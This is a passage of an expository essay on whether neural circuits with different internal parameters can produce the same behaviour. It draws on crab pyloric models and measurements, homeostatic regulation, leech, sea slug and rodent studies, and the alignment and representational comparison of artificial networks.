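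The figure of 2.2 per cent is a share of one grid, built from hand-picked cells and widely spaced synaptic strengths, and a different choice of cells or strengths would change it. With randomly chosen cells, it would presumably be much lower. Zang and Marder (2023), in *Neuronal morphology enhances robustness to perturbations of channel densities*, note that random sampling of conductances rarely yields a neuron with the desired properties, even though many sets of conductances do. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, studied a population of newer pyloric models with nine currents in each cell, and found that the circuits tolerated less variation in their cells than in their synapses.

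### From models to lobsters

Prinz, Bucher and Marder suggested that real circuits may vary as their models do, with each animal arriving at its own combination of strengths. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to question whether a database of models is an adequate tool for deciding how nervous systems are built. They argued that no one had shown that nervous systems can have completely different underlying configurations and still behave as they do in experiments.

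A simulation can show that the equations allow many solutions, but not that development and natural selection leave animals scattered among them. Lobsters might use only a small part of that range. Neuromodulators make the real pyloric circuit produce many different patterns, and Prinz, Bucher and Marder acknowledged that requiring their models to cope with neuromodulators could rule out some of the 452,516. They also acknowledged that a synapse that looks dispensable in the models may be needed to keep a real circuit's rhythm regular, because their model cells all behaved periodically when isolated, while real cells can be chaotic. Circuits with matching rhythms can also respond differently to stress, as *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* notes of pyloric circuits at extreme temperatures.

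The 2004 paper contains a partial reply. Its stated aim was to find out how tightly a circuit's parameters need regulating, not to study the pyloric circuit for its own sake. It called its models "semi-realistic" and said only that there could be considerable variability between animals. It also compared the models with biological findings that were not used to select them. In both the successful models and experiments on real pyloric circuits, the pacemaker's connection to LP tended to have a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one, and the slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong. The synapse from PY to LP also tended to be strong, while the one from LP to PY tended to be weak.

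That agreement is some reason to trust the model, but it concerns typical values. It would hold just as well if all lobsters had nearly the same synapses, so it does not settle the dispute with Nowotny and colleagues about how much animals vary. Only measurements in animals can settle that. In philosophical terms, the simulations support realizability, meaning that other mechanisms could produce the same rhythm, but multiple realization in existing lobsters remains a prediction.

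### Are the solutions connected?

A grid search tests only some of the possible parameter settings. Prinz, Bucher and Marder tested 150 combinations of cells, but each of the three cells has eight conductances and the circuit has seven synapses, so the full model has 3 × 8 + 7 = 31 parameters. Even with only two values for each, a complete grid would need more than two billion simulations. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to estimate which settings produce the rhythm without such a grid.

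The method uses Bayes' rule, p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ), where θ stands for the 31 parameters and x for the measured features of a rhythm. The prior, p(θ), describes which parameters are plausible before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability that those parameters would produce that rhythm. The goal is to find the posterior, p(θ | x), which is high for parameters that fit both the rhythm and the prior and close to zero for the rest.

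Gonçalves and colleagues added random noise to the model neurons, so the same parameters give a slightly different rhythm each time. This makes the likelihood, the probability that given parameters produce a given rhythm, impractical to calculate, because it requires adding up all the ways the rhythm might arise. Instead, they drew parameters θⱼ, ran the model and recorded the features xⱼ of the result. They then trained an artificial neural network to take in xⱼ and output a probability distribution q over parameters, adjusting its weights to minimise the sum of −log q(θⱼ | xⱼ). This sum is small when the network assigns high probability to the parameters that produced each result. The method learns from all the simulations, unlike a search that discards every failure. After training, the network can take in the features of a real recording and output a distribution over the parameters that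 might have produced them.

Gonçalves and colleagues used 18 features to describe a recording from one crab. As in the earlier work, many of the conductances could take a wide range of values. They picked two solutions with very different parameters and found a route between them along which the posterior stayed high. The simulated rhythm barely changed along this route. When they stepped off it in the direction where the posterior fell fastest, the circuit soon stopped producing the pyloric rhythm.

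The 6x machine's weights can change from 1 and 6 to 6 and 1 by way of 2 and 3, one rising as the other falls, without changing the output. Modellers call directions like this sloppy. They call directions across the curve stiff, because a step along them changes the output at once. The machine's negative solutions are disconnected from its positive ones. To get from 2 and 3 to −2 and −3, the first weight has to pass through zero, where the machine outputs zero instead of 6x.

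If the parameter combinations that produce a rhythm form one connected region, a growing animal's circuit could in principle move from any combination to any other through small changes and keep its rhythm throughout. But finding a route between two combinations does not show that all of them are connected. Gonçalves and colleagues say that it is hard to rule out an isolated region that the method has missed.

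The search method can also distort the apparent range of solutions. Gonçalves and colleagues compared their method with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates, on a single-neuron model with eight parameters. The genetic algorithm's best solutions matched the data equally well but clustered in small parts of the solution space, so someone who relied on it would have thought the neuron far more constrained than it was. They also varied how many features of the data the model had to match. When it had to match only the number of spikes, the range of solutions was broad, and many solutions got the spike timing wrong. Requiring four features and then seven narrowed the range, for some parameters much more than for others.

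### How parameters compensate

A parameter can vary widely either because it hardly affects the rhythm or because other parameters compensate for its effect. When Gonçalves and colleagues drew each parameter of the 31-parameter model independently from its own range of successful values, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm, which shows that the values that work depend on one another. Plots of two parameters at a time gave little sign of this dependence, since most pairs were only weakly correlated.

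A machine with three multipliers shows why these findings are compatible. It multiplies its input x by w₁, w₂ and w₃, so it outputs 6x whenever w₁w₂w₃ = 6. If w₁ is 1, w₂ can be 1 (with w₃ at 6), 6 (with w₃ at 1), or almost any other value. In a plot of all the solutions, w₁ and w₂ seem only weakly related. But if w₃ is fixed at 1, w₁ and w₂ must multiply to 6, so each determines the other.

Gonçalves and colleagues did the equivalent with the circuit by holding 29 of a successful circuit's parameters fixed and working out which values of the other two would preserve the rhythm. They did this for every pair of parameters in 500 circuits. The permitted ranges were now narrow, and the values within a pair were often strongly correlated. The two parameters often compensated for each other in much the same way across circuits. The correlations were strongest between conductances of the same cell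 and mostly weak between different cells.

In all three model cells, a fast potassium conductance was higher when the conductance that opens at low voltage was higher. The first current makes a cell less likely to fire and the second makes it more likely, so it makes sense that they would offset each other. Experimenters had already seen this in PD and LP neurons, where making the cells produce more of the potassium channel also increased the other current. In the model, the low-voltage conductance could also compensate for a change in the strength of the synapse onto the same cell. This fits experiments too, although the agreement is qualitative in both cases.

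Prinz, Bucher and Marder wrote that a circuit may not need every parameter finely tuned, while Gonçalves and colleagues later concluded that circuits do need fine tuning. The disagreement is mostly about wording. No single conductance needs a particular value, but once most of them are set, the rest can vary only a little without disrupting the rhythm.

One proposal for how a cell arrives at a suitable combination of conductances is that they vary together in ways that preserve the neuron's function. Taylor, Goaillard and Marder (2009) describe this proposal in *How multiple conductances determine electrophysiological properties*, and they built a large population of LP models to test whether such correlations are necessary. Another possibility is that the cell regulates its pattern of activity instead of individual conductances. In some models, it senses its own activity and adjusts its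 conductances until the activity reaches a target. Such a cell does not always settle. *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage* describes a simulated neuron whose activity seemed to be on target after five minutes, but whose conductances kept drifting because small changes in some combinations of them barely affected its activity. These changes added up, and by minute 50 the neuron was firing steadily.

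## Do real animals differ inside while behaving alike?

To find out whether living animals differ as much as the simulated pyloric circuits do, researchers have to measure the same quantity in many individuals. Crabs and lobsters are good for this because researchers can identify the same neurons in every animal. Every crab has exactly one LP neuron, so a difference between two crabs' LP neurons isn't the result of comparing two kinds of cell.

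### Channels and synapses in crabs

Neurons of the same type can differ in their electrical properties from one animal to another. Eve Marder's laboratory measured three potassium currents in LP neurons of the crab *Cancer borealis*, using a voltage clamp, which holds a cell at a chosen voltage and records how much current flows. The laboratory also counted the messenger RNA (mRNA) for the channels that carry these currents. Cells make proteins from mRNA, the working copies of genes, so the count indicates how many channels of a given type a cell is producing. The currents varied two- to fourfold between crabs, and so did the mRNA. For at least two of the channel types, cells with more mRNA also had more current.

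*Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters* (Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues, 2009) gives two reasons why measurement error can't explain most of this variation. First, each crab has two PD neurons, and their mRNA levels are much more alike than those of PD neurons from different crabs. If the differences were mostly error, two neurons from one crab would differ as much as two from different crabs. Second, many of the measured quantities correlate strongly with one another, and random errors wouldn't produce such correlations.

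To find out how the internal differences affect the rhythm, Goaillard and colleagues measured several quantities in the same animal. They first recorded about two minutes of the rhythm from each of 69 crabs. The average cycle length was 0.90 seconds, with a range of 0.53 to 1.44 seconds across crabs. Within one crab, it varied by only about 1.5 per cent. The timing of each burst stretched or shrank with the cycle, so LP began firing at about the same phase (fraction of the cycle) in fast and slow crabs. Lobsters are similar. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, which analyses recordings of 346 pyloric circuits, cites a two- to threefold range in the lobster's cycle length, with phases that vary little. So when biologists say that these animals produce the same rhythm, they mean that the bursts keep the same order and proportions even though the speed differs.

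Next came the synapses. The pacemaker neurons AB and PD fire almost together, so an electrode in LP records the sum of their inhibition. Goaillard and colleagues separated the two parts by using the fact that the current from AB stops at about −70 millivolts and the current from PD at about −90. If the synapses have strengths g_AB and g_PD, the combined current stops at

E = (−70 g_AB − 90 g_PD) / (g_AB + g_PD).

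If E is −75 millivolts, for example, PD supplies a quarter of the total strength. In 22 crabs, E ranged from about −85 to −73 millivolts, so PD's share ranged from roughly three quarters to one seventh.

The AB synapse had an average strength of 97 nanosiemens with a standard deviation of 32, and the PD synapse an average of 57 with a standard deviation of 23. If the two varied independently, the total inhibition that LP receives would have a standard deviation of about 39. The measured figure was 29, because crabs with a strong AB synapse tended to have a weak PD synapse. An inward current that neuromodulators switch on in LP also varied almost sixfold across 15 crabs. Marder's keynote abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2018) gives a two- to sixfold range for many of the parameters that matter to these circuits, and describes each animal as having found its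 own "good enough" solution.

### Which of the differences show up in the rhythm

Some of this variation might affect the rhythm, which differs a little from crab to crab. Goaillard and colleagues found that in crabs with a stronger PD synapse, the LP burst started later in the cycle, as one would expect from a synapse with slow inhibition. The correlation was 0.77, so the strength of this synapse statistically accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation in LP's starting phase (0.77² ≈ 0.59). In PD neurons from eight crabs, mRNA levels for a potassium channel that delays bursts were also higher in crabs with longer cycles.

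So some of the variation between circuits goes with differences in their output. A sixfold range in some conductance isn't enough to show multiple realization, because part of that range may go with a difference in behaviour. The differences in behaviour are small, though. Even for the most variable event in the cycle, the start of the PY burst, the standard deviation across crabs was only 0.05 of a cycle, while the synapses varied by 30 to 40 per cent of their average strength.

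There was also evidence of compensation. LP fired later in crabs with more of the neuromodulated inward current, even though this current makes LP easier to excite and so should make it fire earlier. Goaillard and colleagues suggest that these crabs also tend to have a stronger PD synapse, which delays LP, and that the extra current offsets only part of the delay. If they are right, the current makes LP fire earlier in every crab, but someone who measured only the current and LP's phase across the population would probably conclude that it makes LP fire later.

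The amounts of different channel types are also correlated. Across crabs, the mRNA levels for two types of potassium channel in LP neurons have a nearly linear relationship. Other cell types have other patterns of correlation. It is unclear whether cells need these proportions to fire properly. Taylor and colleagues built a large population of LP models, all of which had to behave like a living LP neuron, and did not find strong correlations. Goaillard and colleagues acknowledge that some correlations may just be a by-product of how cells make channels.

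### Neurons with different shapes

Neurons of one type also branch differently in different animals. This could matter because a voltage signal fades as it travels along a branch, by an amount that depends on the branch's length and width. Otopalik, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *When complex neuronal structures may not matter*, traced the gastric mill (GM) neuron, which helps to drive the crab's chewing, in 14 crabs. The neurons averaged more than 8 millimetres of total branch length and about 150 branch points, with standard deviations of roughly 40 per cent of those averages. In some crabs, all the neuron's axons (its output fibres) left from one branch point, while in others each came from a separate part of the tree.

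To test whether this matters electrically, Otopalik and colleagues bathed the neurons in glutamate, which inhibits these cells, in a form that stays inactive until ultraviolet light strikes it. They shone the light on one small spot at a time, between 0.1 and 0.8 millimetres from the cell body, and recorded the response in the cell body. They then looked for the cell-body voltage at which the response changed direction. If voltage faded a lot along the branches, they would need a more extreme voltage to reverse the response from a more distant spot. In each of 10 neurons, however, the reversal voltage varied by only about 4 per cent between spots.

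Otopalik and colleagues estimated from this that the neuron's length constant, the distance over which a steady voltage falls to 37 per cent, is more than 1.5 millimetres. The average path from the cell body to the tip of a branch is 0.45 millimetres. In a long, uniform cable with a length constant of 1.5 millimetres, about 74 per cent of a steady voltage would remain after 0.45 millimetres (e^(−0.45/1.5) ≈ 0.74). The exact route along the branches therefore makes little difference to slow signals, which carry most of the communication between these neurons. Fast signals such as spikes fade more.

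The GM neurons therefore differ in shape, but slow voltage changes spread through them in similar ways. Bechtel and Mundale could reasonably call this one mechanism, because the neurons' electrical properties make the difference in shape mostly irrelevant. This is harder to argue when neurons differ in one conductance and another conductance has to offset the difference.

### Living neurons in artificial circuits

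In a living circuit, many properties vary at once, so it is hard to tell whether other properties could compensate for a particular difference between neurons. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, avoided this problem by building circuits from one crab neuron and one simulated neuron that inhibited each other. They connected the two with the dynamic clamp, which can mimic a synapse as well as an extra conductance. The simulated neuron was the same in every circuit, so any differences between circuits with the same artificial settings came from the crab neuron.

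Grashow and colleagues studied four types of neuron, including LP and PD, and measured six properties of each cell, such as how fast it fired when injected with a fixed current. These properties varied two- to sevenfold within each type. The researchers then tested each neuron in 49 circuits, combining seven strengths of the artificial synapse with seven strengths of an added conductance that opens at low voltage and helps a cell rebound from inhibition. At some of these settings, the circuits performed similarly whichever neuron they contained.

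The experiment shows that synapses and one extra conductance can make up for large differences between real neurons. Until then, the evidence for this had come mainly from simulations. But the experimenters chose the settings by trying 49 combinations, so compensation in a living crab needs some process that adjusts the circuit automatically.

### How one feedback rule can produce different cells

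O'Leary, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Cell Types, Network Homeostasis, and Pathological Compensation*, propose such a process. Calcium flows into a neuron when it is active, so the average calcium concentration, C, is a rough measure of recent activity. In their model, the cell has a target concentration, C*. While calcium is below the target, the cell makes more mRNA for each of its regulated channel types, and while calcium is above the target, it makes less. For channel type i, the rule is:

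τᵢ dmᵢ/dt = C* − C

τ_g dgᵢ/dt = mᵢ − gᵢ

Here mᵢ is the amount of mRNA and gᵢ is the conductance, both in scaled units. In the first equation, the mRNA keeps changing until calcium reaches the target. In the second, the conductance follows the mRNA. The constant τᵢ sets how strongly each channel type responds, and a small τᵢ gives a fast response.

Suppose a cell has two regulated channel types, A and B, with τ = 1 for A and τ = 2 for B. The cell starts with almost no channels. It is silent and its calcium is low, so it makes mRNA for both types, but twice as fast for A. It therefore always has about twice as much of A as of B. As the conductances grow, the cell starts to fire, calcium enters and production slows. When calcium reaches the target, production balances loss and the conductances stop changing, for example at 20 units of A and 10 of B.

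A second cell might have the same rule but a larger leak, a conductance that is always open and that the rule doesn't regulate. The leak makes the cell harder to excite, so 20 units of A and 10 of B leave it silent. Its calcium stays below the target for longer, and it keeps making channels, perhaps until it has 60 units of A and 30 of B. The two cells now differ threefold in A and B but have the same average calcium. They also fire similarly, because the proportions between conductances largely determine how a neuron fires.

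In general, each conductance ends up close to the total calcium shortfall the cell has built up over time, divided by that channel's τ. The shortfall differs between cells but is the same for all the channels in one cell, so it cancels when one conductance is divided by another:

g_A / g_B ≈ τ_B / τ_A.

Plotting A against B for many such cells gives a straight line, as it roughly does for real LP neurons. O'Leary and colleagues ran a more realistic version of the neuron 20 times, with random starting conductances and random leaks. Its conductances varied several-fold across runs, but every run ended in similar bursts. The rule produces the correlations whether or not the cell needs them, which fits the finding that they are not necessary in models of LP. It also predicts that the slope of each line should equal the ratio of the two channels' production rates, but as far as O'Leary and colleagues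 knew, no one had measured those rates in single neurons.

The same rule can also build a circuit. O'Leary and colleagues applied it to the channels and synapses of a three-cell pyloric model, which they started from random settings 507 times. The model developed a stable three-phase rhythm in 99.6 per cent of the runs. When they then added a conductance that silenced the pacemaker, nearly all the rhythms stopped, but 93.5 per cent of the circuits recovered. Each cell responded only to its own calcium, so no part of the model monitored the whole rhythm. These results depend on the values of τ, which O'Leary and colleagues found by tuning a working circuit by hand and then searching nearby values. In a real animal, evolution would have to provide suitable values.

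The rule regulates calcium, so it preserves behaviour only as long as calcium tracks behaviour. When O'Leary and colleagues deleted one type of calcium channel from a bursting model neuron, the cell went silent. The rule brought its calcium back to the target, but the cell then fired steadily instead of in bursts. Deleting the same channel from a steadily firing neuron made it fire faster, and the rule's compensation then silenced it. O'Leary points out in *Homeostasis, failure of homeostasis and degenerate ion channel regulation* that channel types often have overlapping roles, so some can stand in for others. In the model, when a cell loses a channel with no such overlap, regulation can leave it worse off than it was before regulation.

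The simplest version of the rule also doesn't fit some experiments. It raises or lowers all the regulated conductances together, but some conductances in mature neurons move in opposite directions after a disturbance. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that the rule changes as a neuron matures. The simple rule also doesn't obviously explain why crabs with a strong AB synapse tend to have a weak PD synapse, since a shared regulator of this kind would presumably strengthen both.

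### Leeches that may not need different neurons

Work on the leech heartbeat gives a reason to doubt that each animal needs its own set of neuronal conductances, even if conductances vary between animals. A leech pumps blood through two tubes, one on each side of its body. On one side, the contraction travels from rear to front, while on the other the segments contract almost together. Every few minutes, the sides swap patterns. In each segment, the motor neuron that drives the heart muscle receives inhibition from the same four neurons, and its timing depends on the strength of each input.

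In leeches, as in crabs, the output itself varies. *Output variability across animals and levels in a motor system* reports that each leech has its own working pattern in the neurons that generate the rhythm, in the motor neurons and in the hearts. Günay, Doloc-Mihu and colleagues (2019), in *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, used unusually complete recordings from six leeches that included the input spikes, output spikes and synaptic strengths for each animal. The delay between two of the motor neurons ranged from about 0.07 to 0.17 of a cycle on the side where the contraction travels. The relative strengths of the synapses also varied, and a given motor neuron's strongest input was not the same in every leech.

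No one had measured the other conductances of the motor neurons in these six animals, so Günay and colleagues used a model to test whether those conductances had to differ between animals. They fed each leech's recorded input spikes into simulated motor neurons and compared 18 features of the output with the recording. They first kept the relative synaptic strengths at their measured averages and varied the other parameters, but for one leech, none of the 12,061 combinations they tried worked. They then fixed the motor neurons' own conductances at a single set of values, let each synaptic strength vary within one standard deviation of its measured average, and found a working model for all six leeches.

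Günay and colleagues also took 122 sets of conductances that worked for one leech and tried them with the inputs and adjusted synapses of the other five. Between 28 and 85 per cent of the sets worked, depending on the leech. So in this model the differences in output come from the synapses and input patterns, and the motor neurons could be identical. The conductances still matter, since only about 1 to 13 per cent of the sets tried in the original search for each leech worked. In real leeches, conductances could still vary between animals because many values are good enough, even if no leech needs particular values to match its synapses.

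Other circuits may come closer to constant compensation. *Synergistic plasticity of intrinsic conductance and electrical coupling restores synchrony* found that after cells in the crab's cardiac ganglion, which drives its heart, lost one conductance, changes in another conductance and in the electrical junctions between cells could restore their synchrony. It also suggests that variation between animals may be left over from such ongoing adjustments. In the leech model, by contrast, changing the motor neurons' conductances could not make up for unsuitable synaptic strengths.

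### Sea slugs with different wiring

In all these examples, the animals have the same wiring diagram but differ in the strengths of its parts, so a critic could still call them one mechanism at different settings. That description is harder to apply to two species of sea slug, *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris*. Both swim by bending their bodies from side to side, and their swimming circuits contain corresponding neurons inherited from a common ancestor, but the connections among those neurons differ.

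In 2017, Akira Sakurai and Paul Katz tested whether the difference in wiring was real. They used curare, which blocks certain synapses, to stop the swimming rhythm in the nervous system of *Dendronotus*. When they then used the dynamic clamp to add artificial synapses arranged as in *Melibe*, the rhythm came back. So *Dendronotus* neurons can produce the swimming pattern with *Melibe*'s connections.

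Here the behaviour and the cell types are alike, but the circuits are organized differently, and Bechtel and Shagrir count organization as part of a mechanism. The case also bears on Sungsu Kim's objection to Bechtel and Mundale that structures inherited from a common ancestor can be expected to do the same job in the same way. These neurons share an ancestry and take part in the same behaviour, but through different connections, so inheriting the same parts apparently doesn't guarantee inheriting the same mechanism.

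Individuals of one species can also differ in their synapses. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* links such differences between sea slugs to how badly a nervous system injury affects their behaviour.

### Rats that ignore distractions in different ways

This kind of work is much harder in mammals, whose brains have far more neurons and no individual cells that can be matched from one animal to the next. But *Inter- and intra-animal variation in the integrative properties of stellate cells* found that cells of one type in a brain area involved in navigation have different electrical properties in different animals. The paper leaves open whether this makes the animals represent space differently or whether they produce the same representation in different ways.

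Because there are so many cells, researchers often study what a population of neurons computes instead of measuring each conductance. In 2025, Marino Pagan, Carlos Brody and colleagues did this with rats trained to make decisions about sounds. A rat heard a rapid series of pulses, each from the left or the right and with a high or a low pitch. It had to report which side had more pulses on some trials and which pitch was more common on others, ignoring the other feature each time. The same series could therefore require different answers.

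Two things determine how much a pulse affects the decision. One is the change that the pulse makes to the activity of the neurons, i. The other is how much of that change the network goes on to turn into a decision, which depends on a set of weights s, called the selection vector. The effect on the decision is the product s·i. Since i and s are both lists of numbers, the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If the subscript 1 stands for trials on which a feature matters and 2 for trials on which it doesn't, the difference in its effect is

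s₁·i₁ − s₂·i₂ = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī,

where a bar is the average over the two kinds of trial and Δ is the difference between them.

As in the machine with two multipliers, setting either factor to zero makes the product zero. A rat could ignore pitch by keeping information about pitch from reaching the decision network (a change in i), or by letting it in and not using it (a change in s). Pagan and colleagues also divide the change in i into two kinds. The pulse can push activity directly along the direction that represents the decision, or it can push activity in another direction, from which the network's later activity carries it to the decision. Any mixture of these three mechanisms that gives the right total solves the task.

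The rats all performed the task well, but Pagan and colleagues found, partly from recordings in the frontal cortex and partly from behaviour, that they used different mixtures of the three mechanisms. A direct push towards the decision takes effect at once, while the other two mechanisms need time, so the mechanisms differ in how much it matters whether a pulse comes early or late. The rats' behaviour differed in this respect, and these differences correlated with differences in their neural activity. The rats were therefore alike in accuracy and, at a broad level, in what they computed, but they differed in the steps they used to compute it. They also differed slightly in aspects of behaviour that the percentage of correct answers doesn't capture, as the crabs did in the phase of LP.

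### Similar activity in different brains

A 2023 study suggests that animals that behave alike can also have similar brain activity. Mostafa Safaie, Juan Gallego and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex, a region that helps to control movement, and compared the recordings across monkeys reaching for targets and, separately, across mice pulling a joystick. The electrodes picked up different neurons in each animal, so there was no point in matching them one by one. Instead, the researchers summarized each recording as a small number of patterns of joint activity. They then looked for weighted sums of one animal's patterns that rose and fell together with weighted sums of another's.

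After this alignment, the activity of different animals was surprisingly similar. A program trained to decode one monkey's movements from its aligned activity could also decode another monkey's. The activity was similar both when monkeys planned a movement and when they made it, and in mice the similarity extended to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Safaie and colleagues used artificial networks to test whether similar behaviour is enough to produce similar activity, and found that it was necessary but not sufficient. They attribute the rest of the similarity to development, which gives members of a species broadly similar circuits.

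This finding is compatible with the measurements in crabs. It concerns the activity of whole populations of neurons, and the researchers didn't measure channels or synapses, which could differ several-fold between two monkeys with matching activity. The alignment also deliberately ignores some differences. A weighted sum can stretch some directions of activity and shrink others, as the matrix Q can in the two-layer networks of Braun and colleagues, so two animals can match after alignment even if the same pattern is strong in one and weak in the other.

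The tension with the rat study is greater, because both studies describe the activity of neural populations in mammals. Differences between the tasks may explain part of it. Motor cortex has to drive muscles that are arranged alike in every monkey, while a rat can discard an irrelevant sound at any of several stages and still choose the same side. The two studies also looked for different things. A rat that blocked the irrelevant sound early and a rat that discarded it later could look the same by the end of the trial if one compared only the activity that represents their final choice.

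## How can one tell whether two artificial networks work in the same way?

Researchers can read every weight of an artificial network and record every unit's activity on any input they choose. They can't do this with a crab's nervous system, let alone a rat's. Comparing two artificial networks is still hard, because researchers have to decide which differences matter.

### Differences that are only relabelling

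Some differences, such as the order in which the hidden units are numbered, clearly don't matter. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (*Git Re-Basin*, 2022) count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orders for a network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, an image classifier. For comparison, they put the number of atoms in the observable universe at no more than about 10⁸².

Rescaling weights can also leave a network's output unchanged, as in the 6x machine. This also holds for rectified linear units (ReLUs), which many networks use. A ReLU outputs zero when its summed input is negative and passes that sum on unchanged when it is positive, so halving the weights out of the unit makes up for doubling the weights into it.

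Braun and colleagues list other changes that leave the output of a ReLU network unchanged, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. These changes less obviously count as relabelling. The added unit has no effect on the output, but it still responds to inputs, so someone recording from it would find activity that the original network lacked.

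### Lining up the hidden units of two networks

The order of the hidden units matters when we average the weights of two networks. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. It copies the first input through hidden unit 1 to output 1, and the second input through hidden unit 2 to output 2. A second network does the same with its hidden units swapped. Both output exactly what they receive, but averaging their weights makes every weight 0.5, so an input of (1, 0) produces an output of (0.5, 0.5). If we first swap the second network's hidden units back, the averaged network also reproduces its input.

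In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in the order of units are the main obstacle to averaging separately trained networks. To test this, researchers blend the weights of networks A and B in proportions 1 − λ and λ, and increase λ from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss along this path minus the average loss of A and B. In the example without the swap, the squared error on the input (1, 0) rises from 0 to 0.5 at the halfway point and falls back to 0. The conjecture is that most solutions found by ordinary training have no barrier between them once their units are in a suitable order.

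Ainsworth and colleagues devised three ways to look for that order. The first pairs units that respond most alike to the training data, and the second pairs units with the most similar weights. Matching weights exactly is hard because reordering one layer also rearranges the next layer's weights, so they reorder one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until the match stops improving. The third method learns the order by training, which gave the best results but took far more computation. With these methods they removed the barrier between two separately trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set, they reduced the barrier but did not eliminate it.

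*Mode Combinability* (2023) points out that Ainsworth and colleagues had shown this result only for networks with one kind of normalization, and only when the networks were 16 or 32 times wider than usual. Jordan and colleagues extended it to other kinds of network. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) recounts their finding that activity in a blended network can vary too little from input to input, even after alignment, and that rescaling the activity corrects this. According to *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), alignment works better in wider networks and worse in deeper ones.

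Other work supports the idea that unit order is a large part of the problem. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes networks whose units are not interchangeable because some of each unit's weights are fixed in advance. Separately trained networks of this kind can blend without alignment. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a related result for linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices. Their solutions can fall into disconnected sets, like the positive and negative weights of the 6x machine. Reordering the hidden units can carry a solution from one set to the other, though not in the 6x machine, which has only one hidden unit.

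If the barrier between two networks disappears after reordering, that is good evidence that their parameters are nearly the same apart from the order of the units. A remaining barrier is weaker evidence of a difference, because the search may have missed a better order, or the networks may differ by some other harmless change, such as a rescaling. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed weights that solve a task but that no reordering can align, so whether alignment succeeds depends on which solutions training tends to find, as well as on the architecture.

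### Comparing what networks do with their inputs

One can compare how two networks relate their inputs to one another, without matching their units. The usual tool is the representational similarity matrix, which has one row and one column for each input. If hᵢ is the list of hidden activities that input i evokes, the entry in row i and column j is the dot product hᵢ·hⱼ. This number is large when the two patterns are strong and alike, and zero when they are orthogonal. If the patterns are the columns of a matrix H, the similarity matrix is HᵀH.

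The size of the table depends only on the number of inputs, so it can be used to compare networks with different numbers of units, or a network with a brain. Reordering the hidden units or rotating all the patterns together doesn't change the table, but rescaling a single ReLU does, even if the next layer undoes the rescaling. The table also leaves out how activity changes over time, which needs separate measures. Looser measures use only which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours.

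We can see what the matrix picks up by comparing the network that passes its two inputs straight through with one that stretches its hidden activity. In the plain network, both weight matrices are the identity:

W₁ = W₂ = diag(1, 1).

In the stretched network, the first layer triples input 1 and the second layer divides it by three again:

W₁ = diag(3, 1), W₂ = diag(1/3, 1).

The stretched network applies the change described earlier, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q = diag(3, 1). It gives the same output as the plain network for every input. But for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the similarity matrix is diag(1, 1) in the plain network and diag(9, 1) in the stretched one.

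Adding the input (1, 1) makes the effect easier to interpret. In the plain network, its pattern has a dot product of 1 with the patterns for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is equally similar to both. In the stretched network, its pattern is (3, 1), and the dot products are 9 and 1, respectively. A researcher who saw only the hidden activity would probably conclude that this network treats (1, 1) as a variant of (1, 0), though its output provides no evidence of this.

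### When does the task determine the representation?

Braun and colleagues worked out every solution of a two-layer linear network and sorted them into four overlapping classes. Below, the "size" of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

- General solutions are all the weights that reach the lowest possible error on the training data.
- Least-squares solutions also keep the combined matrix W₂W₁ as small as possible, so the network outputs nothing in response to directions of input that never occurred in training.
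- Minimum representation-norm solutions keep the hidden activity on the training data, plus the output weights W₂, as small as possible.
- Minimum weight-norm solutions keep W₁ and W₂ together as small as possible.

General and least-squares solutions allow almost any hidden activity, including the elephant described earlier, so Braun and colleagues call their representations task-agnostic. They call representations in the two minimum-norm classes task-specific, because the training data fix the similarity matrix completely and the patterns can only rotate or reflect as a group. On their task with items in a hierarchy, the minimum representation-norm solutions give more similar patterns to items that are closer in the hierarchy. The minimum weight-norm solutions mix that structure with the similarities among the raw inputs. The two classes coincide when the inputs are uncorrelated and have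 equal variance.

In the two-unit example, both networks are least-squares solutions, but only the plain one has the smallest possible weights. Its squared weights add up to 4, compared with about 11.1 for the stretched network.

This matters if the weights are unreliable. Suppose that every weight is off by an independent random amount with variance s², and write E₁ and E₂ for the matrices of errors. To first order, the error in the output is

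W₂E₁x + E₂W₁x.

Suppose also that the two inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Each hidden unit then receives an error of variance 2s², because it adds up two inputs through two faulty weights, and these errors pass through W₂. Each output also picks up s² times the total squared hidden activity, which on average equals the size of W₁. So the expected squared error is

2s² × (size of W₁ + size of W₂).

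For the plain network this is 2s²(2 + 2) = 8s², and for the stretched network it is 2s²(10 + 10/9) ≈ 22.2s². With s = 0.1, the errors are 0.08 and about 0.22. Strong hidden activity magnifies the errors in the output weights, and weak hidden activity requires large output weights, which magnify the errors in the first layer. If the first layer multiplies input 1 by q instead of 3, the part of the error that depends on q is proportional to q² + 1/q², which is smallest when q is 1 or −1.

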